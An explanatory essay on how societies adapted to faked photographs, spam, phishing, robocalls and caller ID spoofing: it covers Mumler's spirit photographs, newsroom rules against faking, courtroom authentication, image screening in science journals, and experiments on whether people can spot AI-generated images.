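# How fast societies adapted to spam, faked photographs, robocalls, caller ID spoofing and phishing, and who bore the cost

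## Five technologies of deception and how adaptation to them can be measured

Manipulated photographs, email spam, robocalls, caller ID spoofing and phishing were all common ways of deceiving or pestering people at a distance before artificial intelligence could write a convincing letter or imitate a voice. Societies responded with habits, filters, laws and refunds. This history bears on the adaptation argument, which holds that AI risks are manageable because societies adapted to earlier technologies. If that adjustment took decades, or left the losses with people who could not protect themselves, the argument is less reassuring than it seems. Defences built for AI are too new to test the argument directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make societies resilient to AI uneven and largely untested.

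### What the technologies are and what they made cheap

Photographers began altering pictures soon after photography was invented. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *First Major Exhibition Devoted to History of Manipulated Photography Before Digital Age* (2012) announced a show of some 200 altered photographs, the earliest from the 1840s. Their makers exposed one negative twice, printed from parts of several negatives, or painted over the picture. Some were only correcting a fault in the medium. Early emulsions tended to overexpose the sky, so Gustave Le Gray printed land from one negative and sky from another. Others meant to mislead. Ernest Eugène Appert faked photographs of massacres during the 1871 Paris Commune, and retouchers in Stalin's Soviet Union erased purged officials from group pictures.

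Email removed most of the cost of advertising to strangers. In *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton describes a message from a marketing representative of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation as "possibly the first spam ever". It went to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, according to *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019). The first mass campaign came in 1994, when the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services on more than 6,000 online discussion groups at once.

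Phishing required little new technology, only inexperienced targets. In *Early Phishing*, Koceilah Rekouche (2011) recalls how he and a few other young hackers phished users of America Online (AOL), an internet service, in 1994. They opened an account with fake payment details, chose an official-looking screen name, found a chat room full of new subscribers and sent each of them a message from "customer service" asking for a password. AOL staff usually closed the account within five minutes. In January 1995 Rekouche released AOHell, a program that sent the messages automatically and included a help file for beginners. AOL still closed accounts about as quickly, but a phisher could now reach 200 to 300 people first.

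Robocalls and caller ID spoofing grew together because internet telephony removed obstacles to both. Older telephone equipment made mass automated calling expensive and disguising a caller's number difficult, according to a hearing record of the US Senate Aging Committee (2017). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told the same committee in *Still Ringing off the Hook* (2017) that a robocall costs a fraction of a cent per minute. A caller needs only a computer and an internet connection.

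Spoofing is possible because the caller's own phone company supplies the caller's number, which travels as data alongside the call. Kris Anne Monteith of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, told the Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *Caller ID Spoofing* (2007) that an internet caller can generate a false number and feed it into the ordinary network. By then websites were selling spoofing to anyone who would pay.

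| Technology | What it is | What became cheap | When abuse began | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated photographs | Camera images altered to change what they appear to record | Visual "proof" of events that never happened | By 1871 for political fakes | Metropolitan Museum of Art |
| Email spam | Unsolicited email sent in bulk | Advertising to strangers | 1978; mass campaigns from 1994 | Ferrara |
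| Phishing | Messages that impersonate a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access | Posing as an institution to many people at once | 1994 by hand; 1995 by software | Rekouche |
| Robocalls | Calls dialled automatically that play a recorded or synthetic voice | Phoning millions of people without staff | Surge between 2003 and 2008 | FTC |
| Caller ID spoofing | Making a false number or name appear on the recipient's phone | Borrowing the identity of a bank, court or company | By 2004 | Senate Commerce Committee |

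The dates are those of recorded cases, so abuse may well have started earlier. All five technologies have honest uses, which makes an outright ban unattractive. A women's shelter may need to hide its number when it makes calls, and a company may want to display its customer-service number instead of the calling employee's own. American robocall rules allow some political, survey and purely informational calls.

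### What adaptation means

A definition of adaptation from the AI literature also fits the older technologies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as changes in society that reduce the harm a technology does, taking as given what the technology can do and who has it. The paper describes harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restricting the technology acts on development or spread. Adaptation acts on the later steps, through avoidance (making the harmful use less likely), defence (making it less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage once it has succeeded).

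A phishing email, an example Bernardi and colleagues also use, can illustrate all of this. Suppose a criminal plans to steal documents from an arms manufacturer by emailing an engineer there and posing as the IT department. The company can practise avoidance by making staff names and contact details hard to find, and the state can do so by making prison a credible threat. Once the email has arrived, defence might consist of staff training, a warning on suspicious messages, or a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets into the files anyway, the company may still have a remedy if it planted false documents among the real ones, because a buyer could not trust the stolen files.

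When a bank refunds an individual customer for a theft, the loss moves to the bank, which may pass it on to other customers. The refund doesn't reduce the amount stolen, so who paid has to be determined separately from how much was lost.

Bernardi and colleagues write that society "typically adapts" to the risks of new technologies, citing the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions and of smoking in the United Kingdom. They do not treat this adaptation as automatic. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce collisions, and measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues expect sufficient adaptation to advanced AI to take deliberate action and considerable investment.

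### Three stages of adaptation lag

Adaptation lag is the time from the first serious abuse of a technology to a given stage of adaptation, and it depends heavily on which stage is chosen. The stages used here are recognition, defence at scale and lower harm. Recognition is reached when the public and institutions widely know of the abuse. Defence at scale is reached when a widely used defence measurably reduces how much of the abuse reaches people. Lower harm is reached when losses, adjusted for growth in use of the medium, fall and stay down.

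A hypothetical country shows how much these measures can differ. It has one million email users, and in the first bad year ten million fraudulent emails reach their inboxes. One email in 10,000 succeeds, and the 1,000 victims lose $1,000 each, or $1 million in all. Newspapers cover the fraud, banks send out leaflets, and by the fourth year nearly everybody has heard of it. By the eighth year the country has two million users and good filters, and only one million fraudulent emails get through. But criminals have started to research their targets, so one email in 2,000 now succeeds, and the 500 victims lose $6,000 each, or $3 million in all.

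In this country, fraudulent emails per user have fallen by 95 per cent and a user's yearly risk of becoming a victim has fallen by three quarters, but losses per user have risen from $1 to $1.50. The country has achieved recognition and defence at scale but not lower harm, so a fraud expert there could truthfully call the filters a success even in a year of record losses.

The assumption about better-researched emails is realistic. Ferrara cites a 2006 study at Indiana University in which phishing emails obtained login details from 16 per cent of recipients when they didn't know the sender, and from 72 per cent when the email seemed to come from a friend. Recognising a problem also doesn't guarantee that it will shrink. The FTC created a national Do Not Call Registry in 2003 because the public was frustrated with sales calls, but in April 2026 its officials were still telling senators that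 robocalls were a growing threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026).

### Exposure, harm and growth

Exposure is the amount of deception that reaches people, and harm is the damage it does to them. Email providers and phone companies can count exposure fairly well because the messages and calls cross their networks. They see much less of the harm, which appears later in bank statements and police reports or is never recorded.

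Either quantity can mislead if the medium is growing. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, imagines a town of 1,000 people with 100 violent crimes a year and a city of 100,000 people with 1,000. The city has ten times as much crime, but its residents face a risk of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 in the town. Using internet data from 2008 to 2014, Jardine made more than 30 similar comparisons between raw totals for software weaknesses, attacks and the cost of data breaches and the same figures adjusted for the internet's growth. The adjusted figures gave a more favourable picture in every comparison.

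That result is partly due to the arithmetic, since dividing any series by a rising number makes its trend look better. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the divisor. In Jardine's data, the number of internet users grew from about 1.6 billion to 2.9 billion, while data traffic grew roughly sixfold. A constant number of attacks would have fallen by 47 per cent per user and by 84 per cent per gigabyte. Streaming films adds traffic without adding potential victims, so the number of users or the value of payments is a more sensible divisor for fraud.

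Adjusting the totals is still useful. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, reports that payment fraud doubled in the seven years after 2012 but fell slightly in relative terms. The raw total is the right figure for planning police work or refunds, while the adjusted figure is closer to the risk an ordinary user runs.

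### The kinds of cost

Criminals' earnings are a poor guide to the damage they do. A thief who strips copper wire from a railway signalling system may get a little cash for it and leave a repair bill in the tens of thousands. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), which gives this example, counts the cost to society as the sum of direct losses to victims, indirect losses that fall on everyone, and the cost of defence.

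Direct losses include time as well as money. A survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American group that helps victims, put the time needed to repair the damage at more than 300 hours in 2004 and 68 hours in 2009. It covered only 203 people, all of whom had the centre's help. Distress is also a direct loss in principle, but Anderson and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to measure and victims generally cannot sue for it. They add that distress tends to be worst when a bank refuses to believe the victim, so leaving it out most understates the losses of the people whom institutions treated worst.

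Impersonation also harms the people and companies being impersonated. Jerry Cerasale of the Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, told the Senate Commerce Committee that people who receive a spoofed call blame the company whose name appeared on the phone.

Defence costs cover filters, security software, staff training and policing, as well as the nuisance of a genuine message lost in the spam folder. They can far exceed the amount stolen. Clayton (2020), who co-wrote the 2012 study, summarised its findings: roughly $100 per person was spent on defence, while about 10 cents per person was lost to cybercrime in the narrow sense, which excludes older frauds that have moved online. A country can therefore reduce its losses and still spend heavily on defence.

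Lost trust in genuine messages is the hardest harm to value in money. Banks that cannot safely email their customers keep more branch staff, and some people avoid online services altogether. The FCC told phone companies to ring customers back on the number in their records before discussing call histories, because the number on the display did not prove who was calling. Once fake photographs are common, a public figure can dismiss a genuine one as fake, an effect the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

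### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives can show that a fake existed, who made it and how, but they overrepresent famous fakes and seldom show how many people believed them. Experiments test whether people can tell real from fake, but participants often expect fakes and lose nothing if they are fooled. A workplace trial is closer to ordinary life. If an employer trains some staff and not others, then sends mock phishing emails to both groups, the difference between the groups' responses is good evidence of the training's effect, at least for that employer and those emails.

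Traffic measurements are the best way to see how defences perform at scale, because they count what criminals send and what filters stop, but they don't show how much money anyone made or lost. Researchers can learn a criminal business's prices, suppliers and takings by infiltrating it, so this information covers only the gangs they get into. Comparing countries with different refund rules can show who pays under each rule. It is harder to tell whether a rule reduced fraud, because the countries also differ in other ways.

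Complaint files record actual victims, with dates and sums of money, but their totals are hard to compare over time. The FTC received about 63,000 complaints a month about illegal robocalls at the end of 2009 and an average of 400,000 a month in 2017. More calls probably explain much of the rise, but people may also have become more willing to complain, and the agency changed how it sorted complaints during that period. Surveys of the general population also reach victims who never complained. In 2012 Anderson's group could only guess that about half of crime was online. By the time of the sequel, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), several victim surveys had established that about half of property crime was online.

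Company figures need the most care because the companies have a stake in them. Anderson and colleagues note that security firms may exaggerate threats, and that inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers led some police forces to think the problem was too diffuse to tackle, although a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. Banks, by contrast, are tempted to understate losses. British banks reported lower card-fraud losses after 2008, and the same researchers suspected that part of the drop came from banks shifting costs to shops and cardholders.

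## Photographs: what archives, trials and newsroom rules show

Societies have had longer to adapt to faked photographs than to the other four technologies. Most of the evidence comes from court reports, trade magazines, newspaper columns and the prints themselves. Historians can use it to work out roughly when people learned that photographs could mislead and when news photographers turned against faking.

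### Mumler's ghosts and Appert's massacres

In the 1860s William Mumler, a photographer in Boston and later New York, sold portraits in which a pale figure hovered near the sitter. He said the figures were spirits, and many of his customers were in mourning. Artnet News reports that one woman's picture seemed to show her brother, who was thought lost in the Civil War but later came home alive.

A man from the New York World newspaper filed a complaint in 1869, and prosecutors charged Mumler with fraud. The preliminary hearing lasted seven days, according to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*. *New York Correspondence*, Hull's letter to a photographic magazine that year, describes the strongest evidence against him. Two photographers had made similar ghost pictures of about half a dozen people, including the showman P. T. Barnum. The sitters knew a trick was coming and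 watched every step, from cleaning the glass plate to developing it, but none spotted the trick.

The judge released Mumler anyway. He was "morally convinced" of fraud, but the prosecution had not proved how Mumler himself produced the ghosts. Hull blamed the judge for refusing to let the authorities seize Mumler's equipment. A French case gives his complaint some support. In 1875 the Paris police caught the spirit photographer Édouard Buguet with plates that already had figures on them. He confessed and went to prison for a year. Mumler returned to his trade, although he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence.

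The hearing filled the cover of Harper's Weekly, a mass-circulation magazine. "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" the World asked, predicting ruined reputations and confused historians. The paper had an interest in the story, since someone on its staff had brought the complaint. But the art historian Michael Leja also sees the case as a turning point. He told National Geographic, in *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, that Mumler was key in getting people to see photographs as possible frauds.

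The trade in spirit photographs continued despite the publicity. William Hope, an English carpenter, made his first in 1905. In 1916, 47 years after the New York hearing, he convinced the eminent scientist William Crookes with a supposed spirit portrait of Crookes's wife that was copied from an anniversary photograph.

Ernest Eugène Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government of 1871, had a political purpose, and he made them after the army had crushed the rising. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Assassinat des généraux Clément Tomas et Jules Lecomte*, a catalogue entry for one of the nine scenes, explains that he hired actors to restage each event, pasted their photographs onto suitable backgrounds and added the heads of well-known Communards. The heads came from his photographs of prisoners at Versailles, who signed over the rights to their likenesses,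 according to the museum's *Member of the Paris Commune*.

The French government later banned the series for disturbing the public peace, not for being fake. It is unclear how many people the pictures fooled. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote wrote in a blog post that they seemed to convince much of the French public, but two months later, in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he said that nobody knows whether viewers took them for genuine. As late as the 1930s, a historian missed the cutting and pasting and took them for ordinary photographs of staged events.

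### How news photographers turned against faking

American reporters of the 1880s used "faking" as a cheerful word for making up small details. In *I believe in faking*, Tucher (2017) quotes an 1887 article that defended a reporter for turning the "washed-out blonde" in a professor's love affair into a charming brunette of sixteen. An 1894 handbook told beginners to report the essentials truthfully and use their imagination for the rest. By the late 1890s, serious newspapers were promoting themselves as factual, and "fake" had become an insult.

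Photographers took up the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. "Everybody 'fakes'," the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898, and in 1902 a speaker who told the Photographers' Association of America "I believe in faking" reportedly drew loud applause. Most photographers used the word to mean repairing a blank white sky or removing a sitter's wrinkles. The public had noticed that photographs were being altered. In 1897 the New-York Tribune declared that the old saying "photographs do not lie" no longer held, according to PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025).

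News photography was then a new occupation, and photographers needed to persuade editors to choose them over illustrators. Tucher finds their answer in trade and popular magazines from about 1900 to 1911. Unlike an illustrator, a photographer had to find a rhinoceros to picture one, so news photographers presented themselves as eyewitnesses. They came to call colleagues who made things up "fakers." Magazine writers delighted in exposing the worst cases, such as a newspaper that printed a picture of the wrong burning city and another that found a young woman willing, for ten dollars, to hang by the neck for a few seconds and pose as a suicide victim.

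They mostly ignored touched-up snow and sky, which left the boundary vague. The photographer Edward Steichen argued in 1903 that no boundary existed, because choices behind the camera and in the darkroom shape every print. A newspaper reader can accept his argument and still want to know whether the event took place in front of the camera, and the norm protected readers at least on that point.

It worked without requiring readers to recognise a fake, because they could rely on a photographer whose livelihood depended on a reputation for honesty and on an editor who would be embarrassed by an exposure. Honesty also gave news photographers a professional identity, distinguishing them from artists and from the growing number of amateurs. Lighter cameras, faster shutters and newspapers' adoption of stricter standards in general also helped. In Rorotoko's *Not Exactly Lying* (2023), Tucher links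 those standards to a widespread feeling around 1900 that journalism was failing the public. Legislation played little part, and a 1912 attempt to outlaw fake photographs in the United States failed.

The norm did not bind a publisher willing to be disreputable. From 1924 the New York Evening Graphic, a tabloid, printed "composographs", which put the faces of people in the news on models' bodies. American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around* reports that the paper's art department sometimes merged as many as twenty photographs into one, and that circulation reached 350,000. Readers evidently didn't mind the composographs, but advertisers did, and the paper renounced them in a last attempt to become respectable before it went bankrupt in 1932.

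### The digital alarms and the newsroom sackings

Computers revived the fear of 1869 in almost the same words. In 1985, Whole Earth Review, a Californian magazine, put a doctored picture of a flying saucer on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, the critic Andy Grundberg predicted in the New York Times that readers would come to see news pictures more as illustrations than as reportage. Fineman's *Faking It*, a history of manipulation before Photoshop, shows that nearly everything the software could do had been possible in a darkroom. Photoshop greatly reduced the skill and time required.

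In June 1994 Time magazine ran a darkened police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murder, on its cover. Newsweek ran the same photograph unaltered that week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare them. Critics accused Time of making a Black defendant look more menacing. Artdoc's *Truth in photography* quotes the journalist Adam Clayton Powell III, who says Time's editors have argued that its covers are "art, not news". News photographers had rejected that defence about ninety years earlier.

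Punishments for altering news photographs became harsher. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times dismissed the photographer Brian Walski for merging two pictures of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians into a more dramatic one, in which several civilians appeared twice. In 2006 the news agency Reuters dropped a freelance photographer who had thickened the smoke in a picture of Beirut, and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from sale. The rules of the Associated Press, another news agency, allow cropping and ordinary adjustments of tone but forbid adding or removing anything.

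The line between acceptable and excessive editing is still hard to draw. Paul Hansen's picture of a funeral in Gaza won the 2013 World Press Photo contest, and critics then accused him of faking it because its light looked unreal. The dispute was about tone, which the founders of the norm had allowed photographers to adjust. In 2015 the contest disqualified 20 per cent of its finalists, most of them for excessive processing. That was almost three times as many as the year before, according to The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015). World Press Photo responded with a detailed code of ethics, and Tucher puts the next year's figure at 16 per cent. Stricter checking may account for much of the rise in 2015, but the finalists were ambitious professionals who knew that judges would examine their work.

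### Dating the stages

| Stage | Print | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| First known abuse | 1860s | 1982 |
| Recognition | 1869 in New York; widespread by 1897 | Between 1985 and 1994 |
| Defence at scale | About 1910 in leading newspapers; 1930s in most of the press | By 2003 in leading newsrooms; not on social media |
| Lower harm | No evidence | Not reached for sexual images |

The digital period starts with the February 1982 cover of National Geographic, for which the magazine moved two pyramids closer together to fit the page. Leading newsrooms took about twenty years from then to start firmly enforcing rules against altering photographs, compared with at least forty in the print period. Editors in 2003 could apply a norm that their predecessors had to invent.

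The dates for defence at scale are the least certain in the table, because they mark when a rule was in wide use and nobody measured whether fewer fakes then reached readers. Habgood-Coote writes that manipulation became less prevalent after the 1930s. This is plausible, but archives cannot confirm it, because a fake that nobody exposes stays in the archive as a genuine photograph. At Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner and Timothy O'Sullivan moved corpses to compose better pictures and labelled the same bodies as Union dead in one and Confederate dead in another. Tucher's source for this is a book published in 1975, more than a century later. A drop in known fakes could therefore mean that photographers had become more honest or only more careful.

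### Why photographs remained usable

People still use photographs to find out what happened, despite all these fakes. Habgood-Coote explains why in a reply to another philosopher, Regina Rini. Rini argues that a video lets viewers learn about an event almost as if they had seen it, without having to trust whoever filmed it. Recordings can therefore keep people honest, because they may expose a lie. If convincing fakes become common, Rini argues, a video will be worth no more than the word of the person who made it.

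Habgood-Coote answers that viewers have always depended on other people. A thermometer is only as reliable as the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if its user has never met them. In the same way, a photograph is good evidence when the people who take, edit and publish photographs generally follow sound rules. Some people have always broken those rules. On this view, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) add to the breaches and make recordings less reliable, but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

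He tests the pessimists' view against the American illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s. In Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), he calls that press perhaps the best model of a world full of deepfakes. If the pessimists were right, he argues, readers would have stopped trusting newspaper photographs altogether. Instead, photographers argued about faking and eventually condemned it.

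Tucher's research, on which he relies, weakens this test. She writes that photographs were "nearly invisible" in mass newspapers during those two decades, because many editors and readers preferred engravings. Few readers can have depended on newspaper photographs, so there was little trust for fakes to damage. The norm arrived at about the same time as the photographs. Deepfakes, by contrast, reach a public that already relies on recordings.

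The years after 1990 are a better test of Habgood-Coote's argument, and it holds up within professional news. Any picture editor could fake a scene in an afternoon, but newspapers still print photographs that readers reasonably treat as evidence. The norm is much weaker outside the profession, because an anonymous poster has no job or reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote gives one example of amateurs enforcing a norm online. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts that pretended to belong to Black people. It worked, but members of the impersonated group had to do the policing.

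Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) raise a harder objection in *Deepest Fakes*. They argue that if fakes cost nothing to make and were indistinguishable from real recordings, nobody could detect a breach, so nobody could punish one. Walski lost his job because people could see the duplicated civilians. Habgood-Coote was also reassured by how crude deepfakes were, citing a 2022 video in which the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck. Image generators have since improved so much that this is no longer reassuring.

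People can still trust a source when fakes are perfect if the source has other ways to check footage. An editor can ask for the original camera file, call a second witness or send a reporter. Another philosopher, Keith Raymond Harris, therefore advises viewers to trust footage from reliable outlets and doubt the rest. A clip on social media can imitate a news presenter, but viewers can avoid such fakes by going to the broadcaster's own channel. Diamantis and colleagues object that the broadcaster still has to decide which outside footage to believe. Harris's advice moves the work of checking from millions of viewers to a few newsrooms, which is an improvement only while those newsrooms can afford to do it.

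### Courts

American judges faced the same problem in the nineteenth century and at first disagreed. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia admitted a photograph of a murdered man's cut throat and said it could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". A year earlier New York's highest court had compared photographs to painted portraits, which may help a jury if a witness confirms the likeness, and this approach prevailed.

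Courts accept a photograph if a witness who saw the scene testifies that it shows the scene fairly and accurately. Formally, the testimony is the evidence and the photograph only illustrates it. When no witness saw the scene, as when a camera films a bank robbery while the staff are locked in the vault, courts also accept the recording if someone can explain how the camera works, who collected the film and why the result is reliable. Lawyers call this the "silent witness" theory.

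Diamantis and colleagues think that these rules can cope even with undetectable fakes. They imagine a lawsuit over a car crash in which a passer-by, filming her dog doing a trick, accidentally recorded the traffic light. An AI system could have produced an identical video, but she has no stake in the case, the file is still on her phone, and she testifies under oath, so a jury has good reason to believe her. They would therefore allow recordings that someone could have faked and let juries decide whether they are authentic. Courts have also resisted defendants who merely point out that deepfakes exist. An Illinois appeals court rejected that argument in 2020 because there was no sign of tampering.

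The dog owner example is easier than a custody dispute or a harassment claim, where the only person who can vouch for a recording may be a party with every reason to lie. Diamantis and colleagues concede that perjury prosecutions are rare and that courts often don't explore the possibility of editing. According to a leading treatise on evidence, image-editing software has not made federal judges noticeably more cautious.

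If jurors come to doubt all recordings, Diamantis and colleagues think the system is working as intended. But a person whose genuine video is the only proof of an assault would then lose a case that she would once have won. Authenticating the video may take extra hearings and a forensic expert, which a company can afford more easily than she can.

### Scientific journals

Scientific journals are unusual because researchers have measured how often their images are manipulated. Published figures stay in print, so investigators can examine them years later. In 2002, the Journal of Cell Biology began screening the images in every accepted paper, adjusting contrast and brightness to reveal erased or pasted areas. About a quarter of the papers had at least one figure that broke the rules and had to be remade. In about 1 per cent, the editors found manipulation serious enough to withdraw acceptance.

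*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, 2016) covers 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik examined every paper by eye for repeated images. Problematic duplications appeared in 3.8 per cent of the papers, and at least half of the affected papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The share of affected papers was 0.3 per cent in the Journal of Cell Biology and 12.4 per cent in the journal with the highest rate. Image screening at the Journal of Cell Biology probably explains part of that gap, although a selective journal may also attract more careful authors.

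The true rate of manipulation must be higher than the study found, since a search for duplicates misses anything without a visible copy. AI makes this gap more serious because a cheat who once reused an old picture of cells can now generate a new one, leaving no original for a screener to find.

### Who was harmed

Norms in newsrooms, courts and journals mainly protect the people who look at pictures, and have given much less protection to the people in them. Appert's prisoners could not answer his accusations, and some faced death sentences. In 1950 opponents of Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland circulated a composite that seemed to show him talking with Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. Tydings lost his seat, and American Heritage attributes his defeat to the composite, though no one can prove that a single leaflet caused it.

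Racial minorities suffered from unaltered photographs as well as faked ones. Manufacturers calibrated colour film for white skin until the 1980s, and Habgood-Coote describes how it hid darker faces in artificial shadow. Alice Jones Rhinelander faced both racism and sexual humiliation when her husband sought to annul their marriage in the 1920s. The court had to decide whether she had passed herself off to him as white, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How an Interracial Marriage Sparked One of the Most Scandalous Trials*. The Graphic printed a composograph, a faked photograph, that showed her removing her top during the proceedings, as The Ankler recounts.

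The Graphic's photo editor later said that composographs were meant to catch the eye, not to deceive. Even if he was right, Rhinelander was still harmed, because a sexualised fake degrades its subject whether or not anyone believes it. Relying on trustworthy sources does not prevent that harm. Habgood-Coote makes the same point about deepfake pornography, which became widely known in 2017 when Reddit users began putting actresses' faces into sex videos.

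The law was slow to respond. Virginia made it a crime to distribute such images, and California gave victims a right to sue, but constitutional protection of free speech made American legislators cautious. Diamantis and colleagues mention only one federal law on deepfakes, which requires yearly assessments of their use by foreign powers. They omit the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 the Act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain had already banned sharing them, and a law against creating them took effect there in February 2026.

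The American federal ban came eight years after the Reddit videos and about a century after the composographs. It is too early to know whether these laws have reduced the number of victims. The 48-hour rule leaves much of the work to the person in the picture, who has to discover the image, find each platform that carries it and file a request with every one.

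## Experiments on whether people can spot altered and synthetic images

Newsrooms, courts and journals developed ways of checking pictures that don't depend on a viewer's eye. Ordinary viewers have lived with edited pictures for just as long, but in experiments they are not very good at spotting fakes, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't teach the skill. Psychologists first tested this skill on photographs of real scenes in 2017, so there are no scores from the 1990s for comparison.

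### Edited photographs

The baseline comes from two online experiments in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017). Participants were about 26 on average. Each judged five original and five altered photographs, with no time limit, and never saw the same scene twice. The alterations included whiter teeth, added or removed objects, bent buildings and shadows that fell the wrong way.

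In the first experiment, 707 people classified 66 per cent of the photographs correctly, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They recognised 72 per cent of the originals and 60 per cent of the altered pictures. Anyone who called a picture altered then had to find the altered area on a grid of nine squares. They chose correctly for 45 per cent of the alterations, compared with 24 per cent by chance.

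For the second experiment, Nightingale took new photographs to be sure that nobody had edited them. All 659 participants had to look for an alteration, even in pictures they thought were genuine. Overall accuracy was 62 per cent. Participants caught 65 per cent of the altered pictures but recognised only 58 per cent of the originals as genuine, perhaps because searching every picture for a flaw made them suspicious. They located 56 per cent of the alterations on a grid of twelve areas, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. In almost a fifth of the trials with an altered picture, they correctly called it altered but pointed to the wrong place, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

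People who took pictures every day or week did no better at spotting alterations than people who took them rarely, and those interested in photography had a slight advantage only in the second experiment. Physically impossible shadows were not reliably easier to notice than plausible changes. In the second experiment, the best predictor of whether people noticed an alteration was how much it had changed the pixels.

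### Synthetic images and recordings

In experiments, people's accuracy at telling AI images from photographs ranges from barely better than guessing to about 75 per cent. The high figure comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), which tested visitors to a public website on 450 AI images and 149 photographs. In the main phase, more than 37,000 visitors correctly identified 76 per cent of the AI images and 74 per cent of the photographs. These figures exclude pictures that more than 90 per cent of visitors got right.

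At the low end, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54 per cent accuracy for 165 people and 120 pictures. In between, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports 65 per cent accuracy among 136 people without forensic training. These participants judged the kind of pictures that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts.

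Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the fakes. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing results, reasoning that people who post fakes do the same. Tan and colleagues used one image per prompt without selecting. To measure the effect of selection, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their hand-picked images and generated 482 more from the same prompts, without choosing among them. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84 per cent of the new ones. A 54 per cent score on selected images is therefore a fair estimate of how well people detect a careful forger's best work, but too low for fakes in general.

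Viewing time also affects accuracy. When Kamali and colleagues assigned it at random, accuracy on AI images rose from 72 per cent after one second to 82 per cent after twenty. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds per picture, longer than most people spend on one while scrolling. In Tan's experiment the slowest answers were the least accurate, but participants chose their own pace and probably lingered over the difficult pictures.

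The generator can matter more than either. Tan's participants spotted 93 per cent of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Older generators can be more deceptive than newer ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, participants shown one face at a time were correct about 57 per cent of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, and 75 to 82 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose faces tended to look too perfect.

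Accuracy on fakes alone can mislead, because a person who calls every image fake would score 100 per cent. A better test of skill is whether people label fake images as fake more often than they do genuine ones.

| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | Edited photographs | 60% | 28% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | Edited photographs | 65% | 42% |
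| Kamali and colleagues | AI images of people | 76% | 26% |
| Pavão | Hand-picked AI images of people | 52% | 44% |
| Tan and colleagues | AI images of legal evidence | 65% | 36% |

People's ability to spot fakes also varies between faces and recordings. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 American students to rate faces, half of which were generated by StyleGAN2. The students called 31 per cent of the fakes and 33 per cent of the genuine faces fake, so they could not tell them apart. Another 1,901 students did better with older deepfake videos, calling 50 per cent of the fakes and 25 per cent of the genuine clips fake.

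In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking, many of them made by recent video generators. The volunteers caught 52.6 per cent of the fakes, against 70 to 75 per cent in two collections of other deepfakes. They called only 24 per cent of the matching genuine clips fake, so on average they did better than the researchers suggest in describing 52.6 per cent as barely above chance. However, they did almost no better than chance when the generator LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video. They called 25 per cent of those clips fake, almost exactly the rate for real footage.

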